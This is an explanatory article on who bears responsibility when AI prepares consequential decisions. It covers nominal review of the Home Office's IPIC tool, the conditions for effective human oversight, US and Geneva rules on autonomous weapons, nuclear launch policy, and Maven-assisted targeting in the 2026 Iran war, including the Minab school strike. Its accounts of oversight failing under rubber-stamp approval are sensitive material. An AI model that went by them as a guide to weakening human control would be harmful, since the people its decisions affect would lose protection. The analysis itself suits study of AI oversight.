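# Human responsibility for final decisions in AI-assisted work, from warfare to sermon preparation

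## What it means for a person to make the final decision

Armies, hospitals, courts, employers and churches use artificial intelligence (AI) to prepare decisions, and they commonly say that a person still makes the final one. The final decision is the act that commits a person or an institution to an outcome, such as a commander ordering a strike, a doctor signing a prescription or a manager sending a letter of dismissal. Software now does much of the analysis and recommendation that come before it. How much the person contributes depends on what happens between the recommendation and the act.

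The UK Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, has a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). It searches case records and recommends which immigration action staff should consider next, and an official accepts or rejects the recommendation. For example, it might recommend steps to remove a man from the country. One official might open his file, find a hospital letter that weighs against removal, and reject the recommendation. Another official with a long queue of cases might click "accept" after four seconds, and the record would still show that a human decided, just as it would for the first official.

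IPIC makes it easier for officials to accept a recommendation than to reject it. Officials who reject one must write an explanation and tick boxes for their reasons, while acceptance takes one click and no explanation, according to Guardian reporting quoted by EIN, an immigration-law information service. The campaign group Privacy International adds that officials have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. In August 2025 the group complained about these "design nudges" to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, as Computer Weekly reported. The Home Office has told the ICO that IPIC only makes recommendations, that staff consider them, and that the department sets no targets for accepting or rejecting them. Both accounts could be true, since acceptance rates can be high without targets if rejecting takes more effort. Figures on how often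 officials reject recommendations, and how long they take to decide, would be better evidence than either account.

Both imagined officials have formal authority, meaning that the rules assign the decision to them. Only the official who read the file exercised judgment, meaning that they formed a view from the evidence and could have decided the other way. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, notes that a person can keep formal authority while the software shapes their judgment by redirecting their attention and confidence.

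The same person can make some decisions and merely approve the software's result for others in one round of work. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a hiring manager whose software marks applicants green, amber or red. The manager concentrates on the green ones, may review some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The regulator classes the red rejections as solely automated decisions, even though the manager clicked the button. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), quotes EU guidelines that similarly say an organisation cannot avoid the rules on automated decisions by "fabricating human involvement".

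### Who acts, and what happens if nobody does

A decision support system is software that sorts information or recommends an action but leaves authorisation to a person. The label can mislead because a recommendation already contains choices about which data matter and how to weigh them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, gives an example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In 2017, police in Durham, England, began using a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers still chose between custody and rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool. When staff rely that heavily on recommendations, the EDPS says organisations should presume that the system is making the decisions itself and supervise it accordingly.

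Three phrases describe a person's role in a decision, and they differ in what happens if that person does nothing. With a human in the loop, the system does not act until someone approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a supervising person stops it. With humans out of the loop, the system acts and nobody has a say in the individual case. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) gives collision detection as an example of the last arrangement, since people may react too slowly to help.

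The phrase "in the loop" suits a remotely controlled machine, where sensors send information to an operator and the operator sends instructions back. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) points out that decision software mostly has no such return path. Friends and colleagues use the phrase more loosely, to mean only that someone keeps you informed. The paper's title refers to the habit, akin to greenwashing, of using the phrase to make a product look safe without disclosing what the human in the loop does.

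An override is a person's decision to reject or change what the system recommended. Nominal review and automation bias can each prevent one. Nominal review is approval by a person who lacks the time, information or power to decide otherwise. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output and discount evidence against it, and it can affect even a reviewer with enough time, information and power. Either might explain the four-second click. The ministry needs more staff or fewer cases if the queue caused it, but more time alone may change little if the cause was trust in the tool.

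### Four senses of "responsible"

Suppose the best candidate was among the applicants the manager rejected at a glance. Who is responsible? *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates four senses of "responsibility", following the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart.

Causal responsibility is the broadest kind, since an actor has it by being one of several causes of an outcome. The manager who clicked, the vendor who supplied the scoring method, the employer who bought the tool and the software itself all have it.

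Role responsibility covers the duties that come with a position. The manager has it before anything goes wrong. Porter and colleagues propose criteria for whether an institution has assigned a role properly: the duty should be clear, suit the setting, be achievable with the support available, and not conflict with the person's other duties. An employer who gives a manager one afternoon to go through four hundred red files has assigned a duty that nobody could carry out.

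Moral responsibility, in the sense of deserving blame, requires more. The manager must have been a cause of the rejection, had a practical chance to act differently, and been able to foresee the consequences. He must also have failed in a duty or in the care that people owe one another. Reviewers seem to sense some of this themselves. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link to a drone crash, than participants who had one. These feelings do not settle what anyone deserves, but they suggest that a reviewer with no real choice will experience the role as somebody else's.

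Legal liability means owing compensation or facing punishment. For most crimes, prosecutors in common-law countries have to prove both a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind. For negligence, a claimant has to show a duty of care, a breach of it, and harm within the duty's scope that the breach caused. No legal system treats AI as a person, so liability falls on people and institutions. It often falls on someone other than the person who made the final decision, because employers can have to pay compensation for wrongs that their employees commit. This rule is hard to reconcile with the account given by Porter and colleagues, who list causation as a necessary condition of liability. *What's my role?* (2024), which builds on their work, accepts that the law can hold one party accountable for another's act even when the first party did nothing to cause it.

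An institution that makes an employee "responsible for the final decision" has, in these terms, assigned a role. Whether the employee deserves blame for a mistake, or owes anything for it, depends on what the employee could know and do, and on the law.

### Three reasons for wanting a person

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine reasons why a regulator might want a human in a decision process. Some, such as protecting jobs or slowing a system down, have little to do with the quality of the decision. Three directly concern who should decide: people catch errors, someone must be answerable, and some decisions are something one person owes another.

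The argument that human reviewers catch errors is the easiest to test. Michigan's unemployment agency once let a system called MIDAS accuse people of fraud and start taking money from their wages and tax refunds with no human involved. A later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% when a human reviewer took part. The comparison is rough, since the two groups of cases may have differed, and 44% is still a very high error rate. But it shows that the argument depends on the reviewer knowing something the system does not, or being able to check what it got wrong. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a treatment-risk calculator that assumes blood transfusions are available. A doctor can correct for that if she knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and refuses transfusions, but not if she sees only the calculator's output.

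Answerability is a different demand, which comes from the worry that institutions will hide behind software and leave a harm for which no person can fairly answer (philosophers call this a responsibility gap). A person can answer for a decision without improving it, provided they really made it and can give reasons for it. Crootof and colleagues think it may be legitimate to hold a reviewer responsible if they have "the power, information, judgment, and time" to make the final decision. A reviewer without these risks becoming a moral crumple zone, Madeleine Elish's term for a person who is blamed for a system they had little control over.

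The idea that people owe certain decisions to one another is harder to define. In its strong form, it holds that letting a machine settle something important about a person treats that person as an object, however accurate the machine is. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky has called this view "neo-Luddite". A weaker form, which Crootof and colleagues find more palatable, values human decision-makers for what they can do for the person concerned, such as listening to an objection or considering an unusual circumstance. An essay on the law-review site Jotwell draws on the US Supreme Court's ruling in *Morgan v. United States* that the official who hears a case must also decide it. By that reasoning, a court fails a litigant if a sympathetic clerk collects the evidence and software gives the verdict. The reviewer has to consider the person as well as the output, and Ji would add that the person needs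 a chance to understand and question the decision.

These demands can conflict. To reduce errors, US Navy pilots keep their hands off the control stick while a catapult launches their F/A-18 from a carrier, because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably than they do. They still watch the launch and remain responsible for it (Kahn, 2025, *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*). Sampling raises a different conflict. An employer who only wants to find errors can examine a fraction of past decisions, and the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) gives 10% as an example. That may be a sensible audit, but it does nothing for an applicant in the other 90% who thinks a person should have read her file.

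### What a reviewer needs in order to be effective

If approval alone proves so little, we need a standard for telling effective review from ineffective review. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and sets out four conditions, all of which a reviewer must meet to achieve it.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or to its effects. How much power is enough depends on the setting. A factory robot may need a stop button, while a university admissions committee may only need to be able to disregard a ranking. A broken stop button does not count, nor does the chance to object in a workplace that ignores objections by default. Sterz and colleagues call these pseudo-options. An unattractive option does count, so a worker who can halt a production line at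 great expense still has the power to halt it. In a real failure in 2020, England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students got lower marks than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to alter how the algorithm was applied.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would do. The reviewer can be unsure about a lot and still know enough to act. Time matters mainly because it limits what the reviewer can learn. Someone with a few seconds to respond to a warning may never find out what it is about, and if the reviewer has only a split second to override the system, they lose causal power too.

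Self-control is the capacity to choose any available course of action and carry it out. Exhaustion or boredom can remove it. If watching a fleet of driverless cars is so dull that an ordinary person's mind must wander, even a conscientious employee will fail to oversee them. A reliable system makes this worse, because it is reasonable to look elsewhere when the machine is nearly always right, and carelessness becomes a habit after a long run without trouble. A person can act very quickly and still be in control, as when a worker hits the stop button by reflex milliseconds before a robot injures someone.

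A reviewer has fitting intentions if they want to do the job properly. A racist who oversees university admissions could have all the other qualifications and use them to mark down applicants of colour. Milder conflicts are presumably more common. A hiring manager tasked with finding the strongest candidates may resist adding apparently weaker ones to correct an unfair shortlist. Sterz and colleagues also warn that reviewers who must file a report explaining every override may let doubtful outputs stand. According to its critics, IPIC requires this kind of paperwork when a reviewer overrides it.

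Sterz and colleagues adopt a definition in which a morally responsible person is one who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control. An effective reviewer is therefore a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. Under this definition, an employer cannot consistently claim both that its reviewer had no means of catching an error and that the reviewer deserves the blame for missing it. The definition also lets several parties share responsibility, including the organisation that deployed the system.

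One weakness of these conditions is that "sufficient" knowledge and power are matters of degree, and Sterz and colleagues leave the threshold open on purpose because it varies with the setting. An institution may learn only after something has gone wrong that its reviewers knew too little. It is also easy to claim that the conditions hold. Kaya and Bogers say that recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, work in line with them, because the recruiters take part from the job advertisement onwards and answer for the final list. That is decent evidence that the recruiters have power and knowledge, but weaker evidence that they stay attentive on a busy day. Because the standard is built around risk, it also leaves out part of what people may owe one another. A reviewer could meet all four conditions without ever hearing from the person the decision affects.

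Regulators have addressed many of the same points in more practical terms. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act lists what providers of high-risk systems must enable overseers to do, and the EDPS checklist describes arrangements an organisation can look for in its own offices.

| Condition | Nearest provision in Article 14 | Examples from the EDPS checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Disregard, override or reverse an output; stop the system | A job description that mentions overriding; authority to halt the system without reprisal |
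| Epistemic access | Understand the system's capacities and limits; interpret its output correctly | Plain-language reasons; confidence scores; training on known failures |
| Self-control | Stay aware of automation bias; remain free not to use the system | A maximum workload per shift; no other tasks during review; rotation between tasks |
| Fitting intentions | No direct equivalent | Training in ethical decision-making |

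Sterz and colleagues observe that the gap in the last row follows from the law's concern with conduct. They find another gap in the knowledge provisions, which cover the system's output but do not mention its input. A reviewer who cannot see what went into a score will struggle to tell whether it is wrong. The EDPS adds that if a system needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm, the fault lies in its design, which no reviewer can fix, and an organisation should not use the system until it has dealt with the risks.

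## Rules on human judgment in the use of weapons

The EU's AI Act exempts military systems, so Article 14 does not apply to software that picks targets for soldiers. The laws of war require armies to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. Those laws predate AI and do not specify how much human involvement an attack requires. Some governments have added their own policies. The US Department of Defense issued *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023.

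### What the US directive requires

Directive 3000.09 sorts weapons by what the operator does. An autonomous weapon system, "once activated, can select and engage [attack] targets without further intervention by an operator". The directive calls such a system operator-supervised if an operator can watch it and halt it, which corresponds to a human on the loop. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A missile that steers itself to a ship is semi-autonomous if a person chose the ship, even if nobody can call the missile back.

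These categories depend little on how advanced the weapon is. Israel's Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radars by itself in the early 1990s, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) argues that it already met the Pentagon's definition of autonomous. The same article describes a much newer drone, Anduril's Altius, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target. If so, the Altius is semi-autonomous, though a change of orders could make it autonomous without any change to the aircraft.

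The central rule is that commanders and operators must be able to "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper, the US government explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because the right level differs between weapons, settings and even functions of one weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a briefing for members of Congress, adds that judgment means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. A person can make all of these decisions before launch.

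Some readers find a stronger duty in the directive. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), by Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani, says that operators must in practice be able to understand, intervene in and override the system. The directive does call for a way to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that behave in unintended ways, but that is much less than a veto over each strike. The directive also expressly allows for weapons that need no "further intervention".

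The directive therefore does not ban autonomous weapons. Breaking Defense (2023) quoted a Pentagon official as saying that the 2023 revision does not "prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". The directive also does not require a person to approve each attack. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies about the earlier version, pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the department's policy.

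The directive adds a review by senior officials to the usual one for new weapons. Before formal development of an autonomous weapon begins, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it. Before troops receive it, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition. The deputy secretary can waive the review for "urgent military need".

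The weapon must also pass realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. The tests must show that it finishes its attacks within the time and area its commander intended or, if it can't, stops or requests instructions from an operator. If the software later changes, for instance through machine learning, the department must test it again.

Outsiders can't easily tell how often anyone has used this route. Just Security found no reports that the United States has fielded a fully autonomous offensive weapon, and no Pentagon statement denying it. Congress should know more, because the department must report to it each year on approvals and deployments until the end of 2029, and a fiscal year 2026 law requires notice of any waiver.

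### An air-defence system at night

Suppose the commander of a coastal base expects a missile attack. At 18:00 she sets an air-defence system to fire automatically between 22:00 and 04:00. It may fire only at objects that approach from the sea, fly low at more than 400 kilometres an hour, and send no friendly identification code. At 02:13 a missile meets all the conditions and the system shoots it down within five seconds. An operator is watching and could press a stop button, but he has barely noticed the missile when it explodes.

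The commander made the final decision eight hours before the shot, when her order committed the base to firing at whatever met the conditions. Nobody selected this particular missile as a target, so the weapon counts as autonomous and operator-supervised. The directive exempts such systems from the senior review when they defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks and aim at objects rather than people. The requirements on design, testing and judgment still apply.

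The commander's judgment looks adequate here. Very little that flies low and fast towards a military base from the sea is harmless, so a decision about the whole class is almost as good as a decision about each missile would have been, and a person could not have made the second kind in time. Mako and Al-Thani make a similar comparison when they say that a defensive counter-drone system may need less human input in the moment than a loitering munition over a city. (A loitering munition is a drone that circles until it finds a target and then crashes into it.)

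If the object at 02:13 turned out to be a business jet with a failed transponder, and everyone aboard had died, several people might have to answer for the deaths, depending on what each could have known.

- If a flight path to a civilian airport crosses the sector and the commander never checked, she failed to take a feasible precaution, and she failed at 18:00.
- If her limits were sound but the software misjudged the jet's speed, the fault lies with the people who built, tested and accepted the system.
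- If air traffic control had warned the operator a minute earlier, he had both the knowledge and the time to stop the shot, and he shares the blame.
- If he had five seconds and only the system's own label on his screen, his supervision was nominal, and blaming him would make him a moral crumple zone.

The hours between order and shot matter because the commander can only judge the situation she foresees. Open water at night changes little in eight hours, but a land battle can change in minutes. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of enemy tanks, which scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. The formation is a "specific target group", so the swarm counts as semi-autonomous. By the time it arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not settle whether the drones may now hunt for single tanks in the area. If the swarm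 then attacks something unlawfully, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible. In this example, it is less clear who decided than with the air-defence system, even though the swarm has a human in the loop.

### Software that only recommends targets

The directive does not require senior review of a program that searches drone footage and intercepted calls and gives an officer a ranked list of buildings to bomb, even if the officer spends four seconds on each building. It excludes systems that are not weapons, and the bomb that later hits the building is at most semi-autonomous because a person selected the target. Maven, the targeting software that US forces used in the 2026 Iran war, largely falls outside the review requirement for the same reasons.

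CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) proposes to redraw the definition so that a software "kill chain", meaning the steps from finding a target to attacking it, counts as a weapon system in its own right. The ranking program would then come under the review. But it is hard to decide where the definition should stop, because maps, weather models and intelligence databases also feed into the choice of a target, and a review of everything would soon become a formality. Just Security recommends a milder step, which is for the Pentagon to at least specify where AI that plans operations and proposes courses of action belongs.

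For now, much of this software is covered by a weaker document, a 2021 Pentagon memo that sets out six tenets for "responsible AI", including oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on how well the memo works. The GAO surveyed ten officials, each from a different project, out of more than 300 AI projects at the Pentagon. Some of the ten projects identify battlefield targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four officials said their project's requirements did not match the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use.

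Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. Most teams had taken at least first steps to follow the memo. But the staffing figures apply to the whole department. The division that helps teach these guidelines was authorized to hire ten people in 2023 and had filled three of those posts by February 2026. Alissa Czyz, the GAO official who directed the review, also noted that the memo lacks the force of an instruction, though the department has signalled that people should follow it.

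### Attempts to change the US rules in 2026

President Trump ordered a new version of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and requires a review every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text by late November, so the 2023 version seems to remain in force.

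The memorandum itself points towards faster use of AI under human supervision. It says earlier administrations "imposed undue bureaucracy", and it calls for "controllable" systems, meaning ones that people can monitor and correct as needed. A human on the loop would meet that definition. The memorandum also says that commanders remain "responsible and accountable", but that sentence refers to duties on free speech, surveillance and civil liberties. The public text addresses responsibility for a mistaken strike only through general wording about lawful operation and the chain of command.

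Congress may go further. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the yearly defence policy bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the draft makes the phrase more specific. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and end its operation. The system would have to send them adequate data and keep records of how it selected targets, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses.

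The records could be most useful after a mistake. In the business-jet case, they would help investigators determine whether the cause was a badly chosen limit or a software error. But in the same draft, the committee urges the department to "maximize uses" of these weapons. The Pentagon's testing office would have to check that the weapons work, and this year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

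None of this was law by late November. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon, and Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform* (2026) reported that negotiators were still working on the final bill. If they drop the Senate's language, it may well return. Senator Jack Reed, who introduced the bill that the Senate committee based its text on, is in line to chair that committee in January, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

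### The argument over "control" in Geneva

Other governments have tried for more than a decade to agree on an international rule under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Informal meetings of experts began in 2014, and a formal group of governmental experts has met since 2017. In 2019 the group adopted eleven guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. The convention works by consensus, so one state can block a new rule.

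From 2024 the group worked on a draft that its chair revised after each round. The March 2026 version defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. This definition covers the air-defence system but not the program that ranks buildings, so a treaty based on it would have the same gap as the US directive.

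States disagreed most about what a person must contribute. Many have long asked for meaningful human control, which means that human approval counts only if the person understands and can direct the use of force. The draft used a compromise phrase, "context-appropriate human judgment and control". "Context-appropriate" reflects the American position that the right amount of human involvement depends on the situation, and "judgment" is the American word. But "control" suggests that someone must be able to affect what the weapon does, and supporters wanted the standard to apply throughout the weapon's life, from design to use. Neither phrase has a settled test. Just Security considers "meaningful human control" as ambiguous as the Pentagon's own wording.

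The United States objected in March 2025 and again in March 2026. Its delegates said that existing law does not require such standards and that they could needlessly restrict legitimate weapons. In 2026 they refused the term "human control" altogether and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". Mako and Al-Thani identify three arguments that recur in American statements:

- The laws of war already require human judgment where it matters, in telling civilians from combatants, weighing civilian harm and taking precautions.
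- A fixed standard would handicap armies whose enemies ignore it, for example by forcing operators to steer by hand when the threat moves too fast.
- Accountability already rests with people, since commanders set the limits of a mission, operators monitor it and lawyers review each weapon before its use.

The second argument is strong against a rule that a person must approve every shot, which would have made the base's air defence useless at 02:13. It is weaker against the proposed wording, because a "context-appropriate" standard can allow for a missile that arrives in seconds. The remaining disagreement is whether a commander who launches a weapon must keep some control over it. Good faith and care describe the commander's state of mind. Of the four conditions for effective oversight described earlier, they come close to fitting intentions, while control is causal power. A careful and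 honest commander could release a weapon that nobody can recall and still meet the American wording.

Other delegations rejected the American phrase as too weak, and by the end of the March 2026 session more than 70 states supported negotiating on the basis of the draft. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the laws of war, answered the first argument by saying that a new text should clarify how existing law applies to these weapons and add measures for the particular problems they raise, such as unpredictable effects. Some objections concern more than wording, such as Pope Francis's plea in 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life.

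Mako and Al-Thani are sympathetic to the US position but doubt that its flexible standard would survive a long war. They cite Lavender, an Israeli system that proposed tens of thousands of people in Gaza as targets. Operators reportedly spent about twenty seconds on each and often approved them with little scrutiny. This is good evidence that a heavy workload can reduce human judgment to nominal review. It is weaker evidence about autonomous weapons, because Lavender recommended targets and people approved them, which places it outside the definition that the states in Geneva were negotiating.

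Allied governments mix the two vocabularies. A British defence ministry policy from November 2024 requires "appropriate human oversight", while the ministry's wider doctrine refers to "meaningful human control" achieved through "context-appropriate human involvement". Australia has committed to less. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, describes Australia's position in Geneva as "permissive in form" and notes that the country did not join a September 2025 statement in which 42 states called for meaningful human control. NATO's 2021 principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", which is close to what the United States proposed in 2026. But not every NATO member sides with the United States. Belgium was one of seven countries that asked the November conference to start negotiating a binding treaty.

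### What the Review Conference decided

The Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without opening treaty negotiations. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the conference gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. A binding protocol is one option. The group's previous mandate was to find "elements" of a possible instrument, so the new one is a step forward, though a small one given that UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026.

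About 100 countries favoured adopting binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* (2026), which relays Reuters. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Russia's procedural objections had also forced several formal meetings to be cancelled earlier in the week, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty remained possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and noted that, in a General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had backed negotiations.

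Support on that scale may not change the outcome in 2028, because the same consensus rule will apply. States that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as they did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, but the United States, Russia and Israel never joined either of those treaties. For now, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) describes, the existing laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, and no protocol under the convention deals with them specifically.

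### Nuclear launch

Governments have accepted a stricter rule for nuclear weapons. When Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States accepted the word "control" in this case, although its delegates refuse it in Geneva. The difference makes some military sense, because an air-defence crew may face dozens of missiles in a minute, whereas a nuclear launch is a single decision that a president would make at most a few times, and a mistake could kill millions. However, the statement is a political commitment, and there is no means of checking whether either side keeps it.

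It also covers only the decision. Suppose an AI system's analysis of satellite data indicates that missiles are on their way, and the president has ten minutes to respond. He would formally control the launch, but if he cannot check the warning, his approval could be as nominal as a four-second click. An American framework of October 2024 addressed this by forbidding agencies to use AI to remove the human from actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's nuclear decision. The framework accompanied National Security Memorandum 25, which Trump's memorandum of June 2026 rescinded together with its "associated guidance". The public text of the new memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons, though it orders a classified annex.

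Some of the principle remains in statute. The defence policy act for fiscal year 2025 declares it US policy that AI should not compromise the requirement of positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders. The Senate committee's draft of June 2026 would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. The draft would still allow AI to help choose nuclear targets, a use that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed to forbid in a separate bill.

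## AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 Iran war and the strike on the Minab school

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published by the Los Angeles Times, reports that US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters for US operations in the Middle East, prepared its target lists with Maven. One of the targets was a working elementary school in the southern town of Minab, where two Tomahawk cruise missiles killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

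Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later told the Senate Armed Services Committee, "We follow the law and humans make decisions," as CNN's Lyngaas reported in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. Nothing published so far contradicts him on who gave the approval. But an officer can approve a target without knowing what is there, as seems to have happened in Minab.

### From sensor data to strike

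Google designed the original Maven in the 2010s to help analysts search huge amounts of video. Google withdrew in 2018 because employees objected to working for the Pentagon, and the data company Palantir took over. Today's Maven Smart System combines more than 150 data inputs. It generates targets, matches weapons to them and assesses the damage, according to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026). Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic, runs inside the system.

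An image-recognition model can search satellite pictures and mark a shape beside a warehouse as a probable Iranian mobile missile launcher, and an analyst then judges whether it is one. According to the monitoring group Airwars, Centcom first said publicly in February 2024 that such models had helped find targets for particular strikes, after it had bombed more than 85 sites in Iraq and Syria. The models can be wrong even when their confidence scores are high. Air Force Times describes an earlier Air Force targeting model that was right about 25% of the time in real conditions, though its confidence score was 90%.

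The next step is nomination. An intelligence directorate keeps a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of places such as schools. Maven suggests additions by comparing classified records with open sources such as social media posts. Staff can then move the launcher into a queue for commanders to consider. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that people used to move such detections by hand between eight or nine systems. A barracks or headquarters can enter the queue without a new detection, because an old database record may already list it as military.

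Staff then decide which targets matter most for the campaign, and a specialist called a weaponeer chooses a munition for each one. Maven helped with both tasks in this war, according to senior US officials cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Prioritizing targets took staff hours in past wars, but before the attack on Iran, Maven condensed much of that work into several minutes, officials told the Los Angeles Times.

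The legal and collateral-damage review depends more on people, although software has long helped them estimate blast effects and likely civilian harm. A lawyer tells the commander what the consequences of a strike would be, "but the decision belongs to the commander", according to Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026). Civilian-harm specialists may also map who lives nearby and suggest a less dangerous way to attack. Their review had become routine in recent years, but it was never mandatory.

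The commander then approves or rejects the launcher as a target. Pentagon policy requires people to select all targets. Planners turn the approved list into a war plan and daily orders for the units that fire. Afterwards, Maven helps assess whether the strike destroyed the launcher, while investigators have to find out whether it also killed a family in the warehouse.

News reports give conflicting accounts of Claude's role in the targeting. Defense One, relying on reporting by Shashank Joshi of The Economist, describes it as an interface that helps coordinate Maven's other models and does not directly recommend targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Sources told Lyngaas that Claude sifted data to flag potential targets. Some of the disagreement may be about wording, since a model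 that gathers other models' findings into a list for an officer could fit any of these descriptions. None of the accounts covers what Claude did, if anything, with the record of the Minab site.

### What is established about Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the military force that reports to Iran's supreme leader. Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had a website with dozens of photos of its pupils, and it appeared in Iranian business listings, according to Newser's *Report human error not AI blamed in Iran school strike*.

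The missiles hit at around 10:45 on a Saturday morning, about an hour after the bombing of Iran began. Saturday is a school day in Iran, and classes were under way. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) takes the time of the strike from the provincial governor's statement to an Iranian news agency.

Counts of the dead differ, and the detailed ones come from Iranian officials. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that in early April the prosecutor in Minab gave a final toll of 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a technician from a nearby clinic and the unborn child of a pregnant teacher. Iranian state media had reported at least 168 children and 14 teachers killed, while Bloomberg counts more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. The prosecutor's figures look the most reliable of the Iranian ones, because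 they are itemised and Iranian officials had little reason to lower the number unless they had counted again. They also include 73 boys, although most early reports called the site a girls' school.

The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, but its military investigators thought within days that US forces were probably responsible, according to *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*, by Stewart and Ali of Reuters. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that US forces were responsible, and no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes.

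### What officials have told reporters

Almost everything known about how the school became a target comes from anonymous officials. In March, reports attributed the strike to human mistakes rather than AI, and nobody had shown that Maven nominated the school. More than 120 House Democrats wrote to the Pentagon that month to ask whether it had.

In September, people involved in the Pentagon's investigation gave the Los Angeles Times the fullest account so far of Maven's role. They said the site was still wrongly classified as an IRGC facility when staff entered it into Maven as a potential target, and that it "ultimately emerged" as a recommended target for the first day. Their account does not establish whether the software ranked the site highly or staff picked it from a list the software displayed.

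Nobody had corrected the record for years. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and wrote a note in an intelligence tool, but the tool had no link to the official target database. That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

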